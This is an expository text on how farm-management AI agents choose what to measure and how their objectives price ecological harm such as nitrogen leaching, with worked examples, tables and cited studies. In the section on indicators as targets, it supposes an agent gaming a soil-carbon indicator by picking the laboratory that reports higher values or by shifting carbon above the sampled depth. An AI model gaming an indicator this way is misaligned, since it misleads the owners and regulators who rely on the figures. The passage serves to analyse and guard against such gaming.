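No farm can afford every reading every week, so an agent has to choose which ones to take. Economists define the value of information as the expected gain from making a decision with a reading instead of without it. Suppose a wheat field is equally likely to be rich or poor in nitrogen. A further dose costs the equivalent of 90 kg of wheat per hectare. It adds 300 kg if the soil is poor and nothing if it is rich. On rich soil, the extra nitrogen washes into a stream and harms the town downstream by the equivalent of 200 kg of wheat.

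| Expected result, kg of wheat per hectare | Counting only the farm | Counting the town too |
|---|---|---|
| Fertilise without testing | 60 | −40 |
| Do not fertilise | 0 | 0 |
| Test, then fertilise only if the soil is poor | 105 | 105 |
| Most that the test is worth | 45 | 105 |

If the test means giving up 60 kg, an agent that counts only effects on the farm will skip it and fertilise without knowing how much nitrogen the field holds, while an agent that also counts effects on the town will run it. The test and the soil are the same in both cases, so the agents choose differently only because their objectives differ.

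Baja, Kallenberg and Athanasiadis (2025), in *To Measure or Not*, trained an agent to make choices of this kind in a simulated Dutch field of winter wheat. Each week for 47 weeks, the agent chooses a nitrogen dose from 0 to 60 kg per hectare and decides which measurements to buy. It sees the weather and the crop's stage of growth for free. Its reward for week $t$ is

$$R_t = (Y_t - Y_{t-1}) - 2N_t - D_t - \sum_i c_i\,m_{i,t}$$

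where one unit is worth a kilogram of wheat. The first term is the grain the crop has added since the week before, so over a season these terms add up to the harvest. $N_t$ is the nitrogen applied, and each kilogram costs as much as 2 kg of wheat. $D_t$ is a charge of 10 for a trip to the field, due only in weeks when the agent fertilises. In the last term, $m_{i,t}$ is 1 if the agent buys measurement $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $c_i$ is the price. In a week when the crop adds 400 kg of grain, an agent that applies 40 kg of nitrogen and buys two measurements at 5 each earns 400 − 80 − 10 − 10 = 300.

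Baja and colleagues based the prices on how much work each measurement takes. They also offered the agent a random number, to see whether it would learn to ignore useless information.

| Measurement | Price, kg of wheat | Purchases per season | Readings per season when free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf area | 5 | 5.5 | 23.9 |
| Soil moisture | 5 | 4.8 | 25.2 |
| Nitrogen taken up by the crop | 20 | 0.6 | 19.9 |
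| Nitrogen in the soil | 20 | 0.3 | 26.9 |
| Weight of the plants above ground | 25 | 0.2 | 24.2 |
| Random number | 10 | 0.2 | 23.5 |

At these prices, the agent relied on the two cheapest measurements and bought most of its readings around flowering, when the grain begins to form. Its median yield was 7.46 tonnes per hectare, compared with 7.86 when measurements were free and 7.30 for a fixed plan of three equal doses with no measuring. By the table's figures, the agent spent about 77 kg of wheat per hectare on measurements, roughly half of the 160 kg it gained over the fixed plan. The gain is also small compared with the differences between years, so the experiment is better evidence about what an agent will choose to measure than about how much farmers would earn from it.

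When every measurement cost 60, the agent bought almost none and its median yield fell to 6.63 tonnes. Lack of information can't explain all of that drop, because another agent, trained without any option to measure, reached 7.21 tonnes. Having many useless choices probably made the first agent harder to train.

The reward has no term for leaching, the loss of nitrate to water below the roots. The only environmental limit is a cap of 200 kg of nitrogen per hectare for the season, modelled on Dutch rules, and the agents learned to apply the full 200 kg in every version of the experiment. Their measurements affected when they fertilised but not how much they applied in total. Better timing probably helped the water a little, because a larger harvest from the same dose carries more nitrogen off the field. Wheat grain is about 2% nitrogen, so the extra 560 kg of grain in the version with free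 measurements would contain around 11 kg of nitrogen. Baja and colleagues warn that the low-yielding versions wasted a significant amount of fertiliser, but, as with the simulated maize, the reward deducts only the fertiliser's price.

An agent rewarded for yield therefore buys only measurements that help predict yield. *Integrating drip fertigation and nitrification inhibitors for rhizosphere-scale control of nitrogen transformations*, a review of fertilising through irrigation pipes, reports that live readings of soil nitrate can already guide fertiliser doses. Such an agent might well buy a soil nitrate sensor, because it helps feed the crop. It would have no use for the same sensor at the drain outlet, where the nitrogen is already lost. Making the drain sensor free wouldn't help much, since the agent took the free random number about as often as it measured leaf area, even though the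 number was no use to it.

Paying for an ecological good may lead to more measurement of it than cheaper instruments would. *An economic stochastic framework for optimizing soil sampling in carbon farming* models how many soil samples a carbon project should take to maximise its expected profit. In the model, that number depends more on the price of carbon than on the cost of a sample. The model covers only one market, but the reasoning applies to other goods. Nobody pays a farm for clean water in the stream, so the farm has no commercial reason to measure how clean the water is.

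### Readings that did not change the planting

Even an agent with plenty of readings may not use them. *SlowLab*, the year-long simulation of four greenhouse compartments, tested this on 48 sites. The agents had to discover each site's crop variety, building and prices. A crop takes 180 days, so the year allows about two rounds. At the end of the year, the agent recommends one set of growing conditions, such as temperature and hours of light.

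Each campaign began with one planting plan and then split in two. In one branch the agent could read sensors at any time while the crops grew, and in the other it saw only the totals for each finished crop. Three inexpensive language models, from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.AI, did no better with the sensors than without them. In 94 to 100% of the branches with sensors, depending on the model, the agent planted nothing new until the first round had finished, so the mid-season readings could not influence what it planted next. The agents could also have stopped a failing crop early, but they did so in only one of 288 campaigns.

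The models' recommendations earned between €28.02 and €29.62 per square metre, close to the €29.34 from a standard grower's setting that involves no experiments. A conventional optimisation program earned €33.62, but the comparison favours it because it started from the grower's setting, which the models didn't have. It also planted two compartments in mid-season based on sensor readings, but gained nothing from the readings either. They may have added little to what the final totals would show. Stronger models might plan better, and the simulated greenhouse is not calibrated to a real one.

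For a farm, this means checking when a reading arrives and which decision it could still change. A bird survey in May can't protect nests from mowing if the agent set the mowing date in March and never reconsiders it.

### When an indicator becomes a target

An owner who wants the agent to act on an indicator can add it to the objective, but the indicator may then become a less reliable measure, as Goodhart's law describes.

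British dairy farming is a documented case of an indicator that improved while the good it stood for did not. Rowlands, Casperd and colleagues (2025), in *What evidence exists on how biodiversity is affected*, report that milk production has risen by 13% since 1990 while the number of animals has fallen by 21%. Each animal therefore gives about 43% more milk, and the carbon footprint of a litre has gone down. But the dairy sector's total emissions have not fallen significantly, and the climate responds to the total. If emissions had stayed exactly level, the footprint per litre would have dropped by

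$$1 - \frac{1}{1.13} \approx 11.5\%$$

without any benefit to the atmosphere. There is a reasonable defence of the dairy farmers. If Britain had imported the extra milk from less efficient farms, world emissions might have been higher. Farmers also had good commercial reasons to get more milk from each cow, so this case doesn't prove that anybody was chasing the carbon figure. An agent told to minimise emissions per litre would be chasing it, and would count a 13% rise in milk with a 5% rise in emissions as a success.

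Soil carbon would be even easier to exploit. An agent that earned credits for raising it could send the first samples to the laboratory that reported 0.40% and later ones to the laboratory that reported 1.46%. The recorded carbon would more than triple even if the soil hadn't changed. The agent could also favour practices that move carbon upwards. Ardö and colleagues found only about 48% of the carbon on their site in the top 30 cm, so a scheme that samples no deeper would count carbon moved up from below as new.

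An indicator can rise because one ecological good replaces another. Suppose an agent earns a bonus for each bird species a recorder detects. Planting trees around a wet meadow might bring in blackbirds, great tits and treecreepers. But Rowlands and colleagues note that trees drive away lapwings, which nest on open ground and suffer more from predators near trees. The count would rise by two even though the meadow had lost the lapwings it was important for.

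### Several indicators, random samples and hidden indicators

The obvious remedy for the lapwing problem is to measure more than one thing. Rowlands and colleagues recommend watching several species, but their survey of the evidence shows that researchers are far from doing so. Of 820 studies of how carbon-saving farm practices affect wildlife, 328 looked at microorganisms, 32 at birds and one at amphibians. The practices helped wildlife in 65% of the studies and harmed it in 8%, so carbon is a fair first guide to wildlife but would mislead an agent in some places.

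How the owner combines the indicators matters as much as how many there are. If the agent maximises their sum, three new woodland birds still outweigh one lost lapwing. A requirement that no indicator may fall below its present level would prevent that exchange, but it would also make the agent needlessly cautious, since a wet spring can reduce a bird count however the farm is managed. Several indicators also cost more to collect than one, and the goods that none of them covers remain as exposed as before.

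Random sampling deals with a different weakness, which is that an agent can look after only the places it expects somebody to check. Suppose a farm has 100 fields, surveyors visit ten, and a wildlife margin costs €200 per field. An agent that knows in advance which ten they will visit can get a perfect score for €2,000. If the surveyors choose the fields at random after the season, it has to spend €20,000 to be sure of the same score.

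Carbon projects have a more developed version of this. Potash, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Measure and remeasure as an economically feasible approach*, studied projects that randomly choose which fields adopt a new practice and then sample a random subset of all the fields. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of the practice from that of the weather. It also eases the problem of the 800 samples, because a project with thousands of fields needs a precise average across all of them, not a precise figure for each. Chen (2025), in *Research Shows the Economic Feasibility of Large-Scale Carbon Measurement*, says that large projects like these could be quite profitable, while small ones may not be. Random samples are worse at finding rare damage. If an agent has harmed five fields out of 100, a random sample of ten will miss all five 58% of the time. Choosing fields at random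 also doesn't improve the indicator itself, so a random survey of species numbers would still undervalue the lapwing.

An owner can also keep an indicator out of the objective and hidden from the agent. *SlowLab* does this with its final score. The agents know the scoring rule, but a private evaluator calculates the result using three years of unseen weather, so they can't tune their recommendation to those years. On a farm, an ecologist might walk the meadows each spring and report only to the owner. The agent would have no reason to manage for the ecologist's count, so the count would remain a reliable sign of how the birds were doing.

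But an agent can't protect what it has no information about. It is probably better to divide the indicators. The agent could receive the nitrate readings and the map of last year's nests and act on them, while the owner holds back a separate survey of randomly chosen fields. Still, the survey loses some of its independence each time the owner uses it. If the owner adjusts the agent's settings every winter until the ecologist's count improves, the count has become a target, though the pressure on it is much weaker than if the agent were optimising it every day.

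## Putting a price on ecological harm, including harm moved to other land

An agent with a nitrate sensor still needs to know how much harvest to give up to keep a kilogram of nitrogen out of the stream. Economists usually answer with a damage price, which is a money value per unit of ecological harm. The agent multiplies this price by the amount of harm and subtracts the result in its objective. The idea comes from the British economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed in the early twentieth century that polluters pay a tax on each unit of pollution equal to the harm from one more unit. A farm agent can use such a price even if nobody collects the tax. It then treats leached nitrogen as a cost, like diesel, and accepts more of it only when the extra grain is worth more than the added cost.

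### One field at four prices

This example uses invented numbers, chosen to give yields and doses typical of good US maize land. If the agent applies $N$ kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, the field yields $Y$ kilograms of grain and loses $L$ kilograms of nitrogen to the water below:

$$Y = 6000 + 60N - 0.15N^2, \qquad L = 10 + 0.001N^2$$

Each further kilogram of nitrogen adds less grain and more leaching than the one before. Grain sells for 16 cents a kilogram and nitrogen costs a dollar a kilogram. With a damage price of $p$ dollars per kilogram leached, the agent maximises $0.16Y - N - pL$, and the best dose is

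$$N = \frac{8.6}{0.048 + 0.002\,p}$$

| Damage price, $ per kg leached | Best dose, kg/ha | Yield, kg/ha | Leaching, kg/ha | Profit given up, $/ha | Damage avoided, $/ha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 179 | 11,935 | 42.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 165 | 11,820 | 37.4 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 126 | 11,189 | 26.0 | 67 | 161 |
| 20 | 98 | 10,431 | 19.6 | 159 | 451 |

At a damage price of $10, yield falls by about 6%. The farm loses $67 per hectare and the people who use the water avoid $161 of damage, for a net gain of $94. The agent, field and weather are the same in every row, so the damage price alone determines whether the farm applies 165 kilograms or 98.

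As with the English wheat planner, the first part of the cut costs the farmer very little. Field trials suggest that this is realistic. Palmero, Davidson and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental and societal costs of maize production decrease by addressing the uncertainty*, analysed trials across the US Corn Belt and found that the most profitable dose averaged 180 kilograms per hectare. At a typical site, though, plausible values for that dose spanned a range almost half the size of the dose itself, and farmers often apply extra nitrogen as insurance. Palmero and colleagues calculate that a cut of 12 to 16% from the dose with the highest yield would reduce leaching by 13% and expected yield by about 0.5 to 1.4%. They value the benefit to society at $230 million to $530 million. An agent that handled the uncertainty well could make much of this cut without a damage price. Palmero and colleagues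 expect farmers to reject deeper cuts unless somebody pays them, so the choice of price matters most for those cuts.

A price inside the agent's objective also differs from a real charge. At $10 per kilogram, the farmer in the example loses $67 and pays nobody. Under a tax at the same rate, the farmer would also owe $260 for the 26 kilograms that still leach, including $100 for nitrogen that would leach from an unfertilised field. The tax would make the farmer want the lower dose, whereas the internal price works only if the farmer is willing to leave it on. The town could also pay the farmer between $67 and $161 to adopt the lower dose, and both would be better off.

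### How widely the estimates vary

In *The social costs of nitrogen*, Keeler, Gourevitch and colleagues (2016) tried to price nitrogen the way governments already price carbon dioxide. They divided the fertiliser on Minnesota's fields into the forms in which it escapes, traced each form to the people it might harm, and estimated the cost to them. The results ranged from less than a tenth of a cent to more than $10 per kilogram of fertiliser, depending on the county and the form of nitrogen. Nitrate did the most damage in the south-east and centre of the state, where pollution easily reaches the groundwater. Ammonia, a gas that helps form fine, harmful particles in the air, did the most damage around Minneapolis and St Paul, where many people live downwind of the fields. They concluded that nitrogen has no uniform price. A farm agent given one price for the whole state would therefore overestimate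 the harm from some farms and underestimate it from others.

The method of valuation also matters. Keeler and colleagues valued each death from air pollution at $7.4 million, but valued nitrate in drinking water only by what people spend to avoid it, such as on treatment, a new well or bottled water. Partly for that reason, their estimated cost for air pollution was orders of magnitude higher than for nitrate in drinking water. They considered the harm nitrogen does in the Gulf of Mexico too poorly quantified to price. Algae there feed on the nitrogen and then decay, which uses up the oxygen in the water. An agent using their figures would treat that harm as zero.

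When Bonnie Keeler and her colleagues estimated the health cost of nitrate in 2016, they left out illness from water that met the legal limit because the medical evidence was inconclusive. *Health damages of nitrate exposure in drinking water* (Keeler, Mayer and Noe, 2025) included fifteen conditions that researchers have linked to nitrate, among them cancers, birth defects and thyroid disease. It put the cost at $745 million a year for Minnesota's public water supplies alone, with non-fatal illness making up the largest share. *Managing nitrogen in maize production for societal gain* (Goodkind, Thakrar and colleagues, 2023) had estimated about $0.9 billion a year for nitrate from maize across the whole Midwest. The totals are not directly comparable, since the Minnesota figure covers nitrate from every source, but one state's total should still be much further below the region's. Most of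 the discrepancy probably comes from which illnesses each team counted.

The damage from nitrate also rises faster than its concentration. Keeler, Mayer and Noe estimate that an extra milligram of nitrate nitrogen per litre in an average public water supply costs $4 million a year, while an extra five milligrams costs $80 million. A fixed price per kilogram is therefore too low where the water is already high in nitrate.

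van Grinsven, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Valuing damages and benefits of the altered global nitrogen cycle*, give average costs for the different forms:

| Where the nitrogen goes | Main harm | Average cost, $ per kg of nitrogen |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking water, as nitrate (EU figure) | Illness | 0.9 |
| Air, as ammonia | Early deaths from fine particles | 3.6 |
| The sea, by river | Algae, lost recreation | 8.4 |
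| Wild land, from the air | Loss of species | 12.8 |
| Air, as nitrous oxide | Global warming | 29.7 |

Goodkind and colleagues use a similar figure for nitrate, 99 cents per kilogram, and warn that the true cost could be many times larger. In the invented field, a price of 99 cents gives a dose of 172 kilograms. If all the leached nitrogen reached the sea and did average damage there, the price would be $8.40 and the dose 133 kilograms. Both prices are defensible, and they differ mainly in whether they are based on damage to well water or to coastal waters.

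Researchers have found the same sensitivity with real data. Gourevitch and colleagues (2018), in *Determining socially optimal rates of nitrogen fertilizer application*, estimated that the most profitable nitrogen dose for Minnesota maize was 165 kilograms per hectare, while the best dose for society ranged from 0 to 161 kilograms. Both the size of the socially best dose and its pattern across the state depended on the valuation method.

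The agent must also choose how much to discount later harm. *Determining Socially Optimal Nitrogen Application Rates Using a Delayed Response Model* (Nkonya and Featherstone, 2000) reports that leached nitrate in western Kansas takes about 30 to 60 years to reach the groundwater. At an interest rate of 3%, $10 of damage counts for $4.12 today if it happens in 30 years and $1.70 if it happens in 60. Discounting raises the best dose in the invented field from 126 kilograms to 153 with a 30-year delay or 167 with a 60-year delay, even though the people who drink the water suffer the same harm.

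Damage prices are still useful, because some decisions are the same across the whole range of prices. The cut from 179 to 126 kilograms is worth making at any price above $4.14. Van Grinsven and colleagues describe how the European Commission tightened its standard for nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant, around 2000. Estimates of the benefit ranged from €0.41 billion to €5.9 billion a year, but the cost was €0.08 billion, so even the lowest estimate justified the tighter standard.

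When the range does matter, an owner can choose the dose that limits the loss from assuming the wrong price. Suppose the true price is somewhere between $2 and $20. If the agent assumes $2 and the true price is $20, society loses about $200 per hectare compared with the best dose. A dose of 127 kilograms keeps that loss below $39 at any price in the range. Leaving harm out of the objective sets its price at zero, which is below nearly all of these estimates.

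### When the lost grain grows somewhere else

The $94 gain in the example assumes that the missing 746 kilograms of grain have no further consequences. In practice, when a farm produces less, prices rise slightly and other farmers produce more. This displacement of production, and of the harm that goes with it, is also called leakage. Suppose that a 1% rise in price leads other farmers to grow $e_s$ per cent more and buyers to buy $e_d$ per cent less. The share of the lost grain that farmers elsewhere replace is then

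$$\frac{e_s}{e_s + e_d}$$

If growers and buyers respond equally, farmers elsewhere replace half of the lost grain, or 373 kilograms in the example. Growing that much takes 0.075 hectares of land that yields 5,000 kilograms per hectare. If those farmers break even on the extra grain, the $94 gain disappears if converting the land does more than about $1,270 of harm per hectare a year.

Whether real land passes that threshold depends on the price of carbon, which is also disputed. Suppose clearing a hectare of tropical forest releases 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Keeler and colleagues used the US government's figure at the time, $38 per tonne, which puts the harm at $19,000, or $570 a year at 3% interest. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the figure at $190 per tonne with a 2% interest rate, which raises the harm to $1,900 a year. The farm's nitrogen cut would be justified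 at the lower carbon price, but at the higher one the harm from clearing would outweigh its benefit, even before counting the forest's wildlife. No forest would be cleared if another farmer grew the extra grain by managing an existing field better.

Above $1,270, the farm should still make a smaller cut. Suppose converted land costs society $1,000 per hectare a year. Each kilogram of grain the farm gives up then causes 10 cents of harm elsewhere, so the agent should value its grain at 26 cents instead of 16. With leaching still at $10, the best dose rises from 126 to 149 kilograms. After counting the displaced harm, the net gain is $45 per hectare at 149 kilograms, compared with $20 at 126. An agent that used displacement only to accept or reject the whole plan would miss the smaller cut.

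Timber provides one of the better measurements of displacement. *It's time to fix the biodiversity leak* (Balmford, Ball and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of US protection for old-growth forests in the Pacific Northwest. The protection reduced the annual harvest there by about 2.1 billion board-feet, but loggers elsewhere in North America harvested 1.7 billion more, replacing about 81% of the loss. The paper calls this market leakage, because it works through prices and can reach other countries. Displacement can also be local, when people excluded from a reserve start farming or logging next to it. Forest loss in the zones surrounding 423 protected areas in East Africa was often faster than the regional average, although it is hard to prove that the reserves caused it.

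Balmford and colleagues also compared two hypothetical projects that return 1,000 square kilometres of farmland to nature. In Brazil, rewilding soy fields would help more species than the displaced farming would harm. In Britain, the replacement crops would come mostly from countries with more wildlife, chiefly Australia. The University of Cambridge, announcing the paper, says the British project could do five times as much damage abroad as good at home, while the benefit of the Brazilian project could be about five times the harm.

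These calculations are exploratory and assume that farmers abroad replace the entire lost harvest. If they replace less, the displaced harm shrinks in proportion. If they replaced half, the British project would still do two and a half times as much harm as good, and it would at least break even only if they replaced a fifth or less. The calculation also concerns productive fields. A wet corner that loses money in most years grows little grain, so abandoning it moves very little production elsewhere.

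A farm agent should therefore look first for changes that reduce ecological harm without reducing the harvest, such as better timing of nitrogen or a cover crop that takes up leftover nitrogen. Balmford and colleagues similarly recommend restoring land that produces little, and raising yields nearby to replace the production a project gives up. They warn, however, that higher yields can raise profits and so encourage more farming. They are right that leakage deserves more attention, since 37% of the 100 tropical conservation project managers they surveyed had not heard of it. But a farm that didn't want to change anything could use leakage as an excuse, because nearly every environmental measure that reduces output displaces some production.

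Large changes can also have effects that a study of one region leaves out. Goodkind and colleagues calculated what would happen if every Midwestern maize farmer switched to a fertiliser that releases less ammonia and then chose the dose that maximised profit minus pollution damage. Nitrogen use would fall by 63% and yields by 14.2%, while pollution costs would fall from $25.6 billion a year to $4.3 billion. The world price of maize would rise by 12.3%, enough to increase Midwestern farmers' profits. Buyers would pay $3.9 billion more for Midwestern maize and $18.8 billion more to farmers elsewhere.

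Goodkind and colleagues estimate a net gain to society of $18.4 billion a year. But they calculated the price rise from buyers' response alone and treated the $18.8 billion as a transfer that cancels out, which assumes that farmers elsewhere would not grow more maize at the higher price. Some surely would, so the true gain is probably smaller than $18.4 billion, though it would remain positive even with a good deal of displacement.

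### Sparing land or sharing it

If lower yields on one farm lead to more farming elsewhere, perhaps farms should pursue high yields and leave more land wild. Rhys Green and colleagues (2005) set out this reasoning in *Farming and the Fate of Wild Nature*, which compares land sparing, which combines high-yield farming with wild land, and land sharing, which spreads gentler, lower-yield farming over a larger area. The better option for a species depends on how its population falls as yields rise.

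Suppose a district of 100 hectares must produce 400 tonnes of grain. Its farmers can farm all the land at four tonnes per hectare, or farm half at eight tonnes per hectare and leave the rest wild. The table gives invented densities for three bird species, in pairs per ten hectares, and the number of pairs each plan would support.

| | Wild land | Farmland at 4 t/ha | Farmland at 8 t/ha | Pairs if sharing | Pairs if sparing |
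|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest bird | 10 | 3 | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Hedgerow bird | 10 | 7 | 2 | 70 | 60 |
| Open-field bird | 0 | 4 | 1 | 40 | 5 |

The forest bird loses most of its population as soon as farming begins, so it does better when farming is concentrated on less land. The hedgerow bird tolerates low-intensity farming and does slightly better when that farming is spread over more land. The open-field bird nearly disappears without low-intensity farming.

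Ben Phalan, Green and colleagues (2011) counted birds and trees in Ghana and India for *Reconciling Food Production and Biodiversity Conservation*. They found more species like the forest bird than like the other two, especially among species with small global ranges, so sparing was the better strategy in both places. Later work in other regions has mostly agreed, but in Europe many valued species, including the lapwing, have come to depend on traditional farmland. Claire Feniuk, Andrew Balmford and Green (2019) found that a mixture of high-yield fields, natural habitat and some traditional low-yield farmland did best in a Polish landscape.

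Critics dispute the framing more than the bird counts. Ivette Perfecto and John Vandermeer (2010) argue that animals in isolated patches of forest die out unless they can move between patches through hospitable farmland. A count made today may miss this, because a population can take decades to die out. Teja Tscharntke and colleagues (2012) add that hunger comes mainly from poverty and unequal access to food, so higher output doesn't by itself feed people. They also point out that high yields don't ensure that anyone leaves land wild. Spray or nitrogen drifting from intensive fields can also damage the spared land.

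In *How Can Higher-Yield Farming Help to Spare Nature?*, Phalan, Green and colleagues (2016) respond to the point about wild land. They agree that high yields alone aren't enough and propose tying them to habitat protection through zoning, payments, or farm support that goes only to places that keep their habitat. The objection about hunger is sound but doesn't settle the dispute, because however fairly people share food, they still need land to grow it.

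In the district above, an agent that raised yields to eight tonnes and kept farming all 100 hectares would leave no forest birds and 20 pairs of hedgerow birds. Land sparing requires the other 50 hectares to be left unfarmed, and the agent usually doesn't control them. So an agent should not count land sparing as a benefit of higher yields unless somebody has committed to leaving particular land alone.

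### How much land the Green Revolution saved

Punjab's wheat and rice were part of the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops across Asia and Latin America from the 1960s. Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder who led much of the work on wheat, often calculated that the world would have needed more than a billion extra hectares to grow its modern cereal harvest at 1950 yields.

That calculation assumes that people would have eaten the same amount regardless of price. James Stevenson and colleagues (2013) used a model of world trade to take prices into account. With lower yields, food would have been more expensive, so people would have bought less and farmers would have farmed their existing fields more intensively. They estimated that without the improved varieties of the main staple crops introduced since 1965, the world's cropland in 2004 would have been 18 to 27 million hectares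 larger, including about two million hectares of cleared forest. That total increase is around a fiftieth of Borlaug's figure. They thought the poverty and hunger caused by more expensive food would probably have done far more harm than the extra farming.

Higher yields can also lead farmers to farm more land. Thomas Hertel and colleagues (2014) modeled a future Green Revolution in Africa and found that this might happen if African farmers could sell freely on world markets, because farming there would become more profitable. Antle and Capalbo (2002), in *Agriculture as a Managed Ecosystem*, complained that both supporters and critics of the Green Revolution lacked the science to judge its long-term effects, because models of crops and of farmers' decisions were too loosely connected. Later trade models have narrowed that gap, but their results depend heavily on assumptions about how people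 respond to prices.

In the nitrogen example, half is a reasonable illustration of the share of lost grain that farmers elsewhere might replace, but nobody should program it into an agent as a fact. Borlaug's assumption corresponds to farmers replacing all of the lost grain on new land, but Stevenson and colleagues' result suggests that the extra land is usually much less than that.

### Objections to the price itself

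Some critics would reject a damage price even if economists agreed on the figure. Joan Martinez-Alier, Giuseppe Munda and John O'Neill (1998), in *Weak Comparability of Values as a Foundation for Ecological Economics*, argue that people can compare options sensibly without reducing them to one scale. Someone may judge that a wet meadow is better for birds and worse for income, then make a reasoned decision without believing that a lapwing has a dollar value.

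The philosopher Joseph Raz tests whether two options are equal in value by slightly improving one of them. Suppose a farmer can't say whether keeping the meadow is better or worse than an extra $5,000 a year. If the two were equal in value, another $50 should settle the matter in favour of the money. For many people it wouldn't, which suggests that they don't value both on one precise scale. O'Neill also argues that some commitments exclude a price. Someone who would sell a friendship for the right sum isn't really a friend, and a family may feel that land where its ancestors are buried can't be priced either.

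Economists reply that the agent has to choose some dose of nitrogen, and any dose implies a price for leaching. A farmer who settles on 150 kilograms in the invented field acts as if leaching cost $4.67 per kilogram. Prices also help people to be consistent. If one farm spends $500 to save a lapwing nest while its neighbour refuses to spend $20 to save another, the $500 could have saved 25 nests at $20 each. But an implied price only describes a choice already made. The farmer may have chosen 150 kilograms because of a promise to the town, and would not necessarily accept more leaching for $4.68 per kilogram.

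The objection is therefore stronger for some goods than for others. Much of the harm from nitrate consists of medical bills, treatment plants and bottled water, which people already pay for, so a price leaves out little. A price leaves out much more when the harm is to an irreplaceable breeding site or a place with religious meaning, and in those cases the owner may do better to rule out some actions altogether.

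Economists often value goods that have no market price, such as an unpolluted sea, by asking people what they would pay for them, but the answers may barely change with the amount being protected. William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 waterbirds from dying in ponds of waste oil. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People seemed to be expressing general concern about birds rather than valuing a particular number of them. An agent that divided those answers by the number of birds would get a price per bird about 90 times higher from the first group than from the third.

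Defenders of such surveys reply that this one was poorly done. A panel of economists led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded in 1993 that careful surveys could give courts a starting point for assessing environmental damage, and many later surveys did find higher values for larger benefits. But the estimates have other weaknesses. Keeler and colleagues point out that earlier US estimates relied on what people around the Baltic would pay for a cleaner Baltic Sea. Van Grinsven and colleagues note that their own figures combine separate surveys for each kind of harm. A household that would pay $100 for clean air and $100 for a clean coast might not pay $200 for both.

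The wording of the question can matter more than any of this. In a review of 45 studies, John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell (2002) found that people asked for about seven times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. Asking what the town would pay for clean water assumes that the farm has a right to pollute it, while asking what the town would accept to put up with pollution assumes that the town has a right to clean water. Which question to ask depends on who has the right to the water, and economists can't decide that.

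How much people would pay also depends on how much money they have. Van Grinsven and colleagues scale their prices by national income, which gives a human life a lower value in a poor country than in a rich one. They acknowledge that such figures could help justify moving pollution to poorer places, and they discourage using them to compare policies across regions with very different incomes, cultures and political systems. Martinez-Alier summarized the problem as "the poor sell cheap." The problem can also arise within a single state. Keeler, Mayer and Noe found that the health costs of nitrate in Minnesota fall disproportionately on poor and rural communities.

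The usual correction gives more weight to costs that fall on poorer people. If a town's income is half the national average, the agent can count each dollar of its loss as two. This is easy to program, but someone still has to choose the weight. It also doesn't account for those who can't answer a survey, including the people who will drink Kansas groundwater in 60 years, and wildlife affects the price only as far as people care about it.

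### Showing the trade-off without fixing a price

An agent can also present the choices without setting a price on the harm. In multi-objective optimisation, software treats profit and leaching as separate goals and looks for every plan for which any gain on one goal means a loss on the other. These plans form the Pareto front. In the invented field, the front consists of every dose from 0 to 179 kilograms. A dose of 190 kilograms is not on the front, because it earns less than a dose of 179 and causes more leaching.

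If the designer adds yield as a third goal because lower yields displace farming to other land, the front extends to 200 kilograms, where yield peaks. A dose of 190 kilograms is then on the front because it grows more grain than 179. Whether a plan counts as wasteful therefore depends on which goals the designer included.

The front can also contain compromises that are not the best plan at any damage price. Suppose a farm can drain a whole marsh, which earns $10,000 and leaves no wading birds, or leave it alone, which earns nothing and keeps 100 pairs. Draining half earns $4,500 and keeps 45 pairs. The best plan is to drain everything if the price is below $100 per pair, and to drain nothing if it is above $100. An agent using a damage price would therefore never propose draining half, although the farmer and the local birdwatchers might both accept it.

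Lindsay Todman and colleagues (2019) applied such a method to British wheat in *Multi-objective optimization as a tool to identify possibilities for future agricultural landscapes*. They linked a search program to a simulation of crops and soils, and mapped the trade-offs on three types of soil. The trade-off between yield and nitrous oxide was strongly curved, so at some points a small change in one brought a large change in the other. Planning the three soils together gave more ways to stay profitable while reducing pollution than planning each separately. Accepting lower profit was useful on the soil with the highest potential profit, while the poorest soil had to be managed for as much profit as possible. Using a single damage price would have produced only one plan, without showing these alternatives.

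Researchers have also begun to use several objectives in reinforcement learning, but the added objective isn't always ecological. In *Developing and Integrating Trust Modeling into Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Jang and colleagues (2025) surveyed farmers about fertiliser plans from an expert and several AI agents. They used the answers to build a formula for how far a farmer would trust a plan, based on whether it seemed competent, well-meaning and honest. They then trained an agent on trust and economic return. This could make an agent more useful, because farmers do reject advice that conflicts with their experience. It might also teach the agent to recommend the generous doses that farmers already favour as insurance, because the trust score doesn't account for harm to streams.

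*NDRL*, the cotton agent described earlier, uses a cruder penalty. It subtracts 5,370 points if the season's water reaches 537 millimetres or its nitrogen reaches 250 kilograms per hectare. The agent scores yield in kilograms per hectare, so the penalty is about the size of a whole harvest. Both limits come from the amounts applied in a field experiment, not from an estimate of damage, and there is no penalty for nitrogen that leaches below those limits.

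Someone still has to choose a point on the front, and that person's interests will influence the choice. A farmer choosing alone can pick 179 kilograms, the point on the front that earns the most. The town would prefer a much lower dose because it doesn't bear the cost. If the agent shows both of them the same front, they can at least see that cutting the first 14 kilograms costs the farmer less than $5 per hectare, and argue about further cuts.

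## Hard limits and caution about changes that cannot be undone

If a farmer and a town agree on too much nitrogen this year, they can agree on less next year. Draining a bog is harder to correct, because peat forms at about a millimetre a year. For this kind of harm, an owner may prefer a hard limit, which the agent may not cross whatever the gain in yield, over a damage price. Economists have worked out when limits do better than prices, and AI researchers have tried to make agents more generally cautious about changes they can't undo.

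### When a limit beats a price

An owner who knew every cost and harm exactly could use either a damage price or a hard limit. In the invented maize field, a price of $10 per kilogram and a limit of 26 kilograms of leached nitrogen per hectare lead the agent to the same dose. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked which is better when the person setting the rule doesn't know what it will cost to follow.

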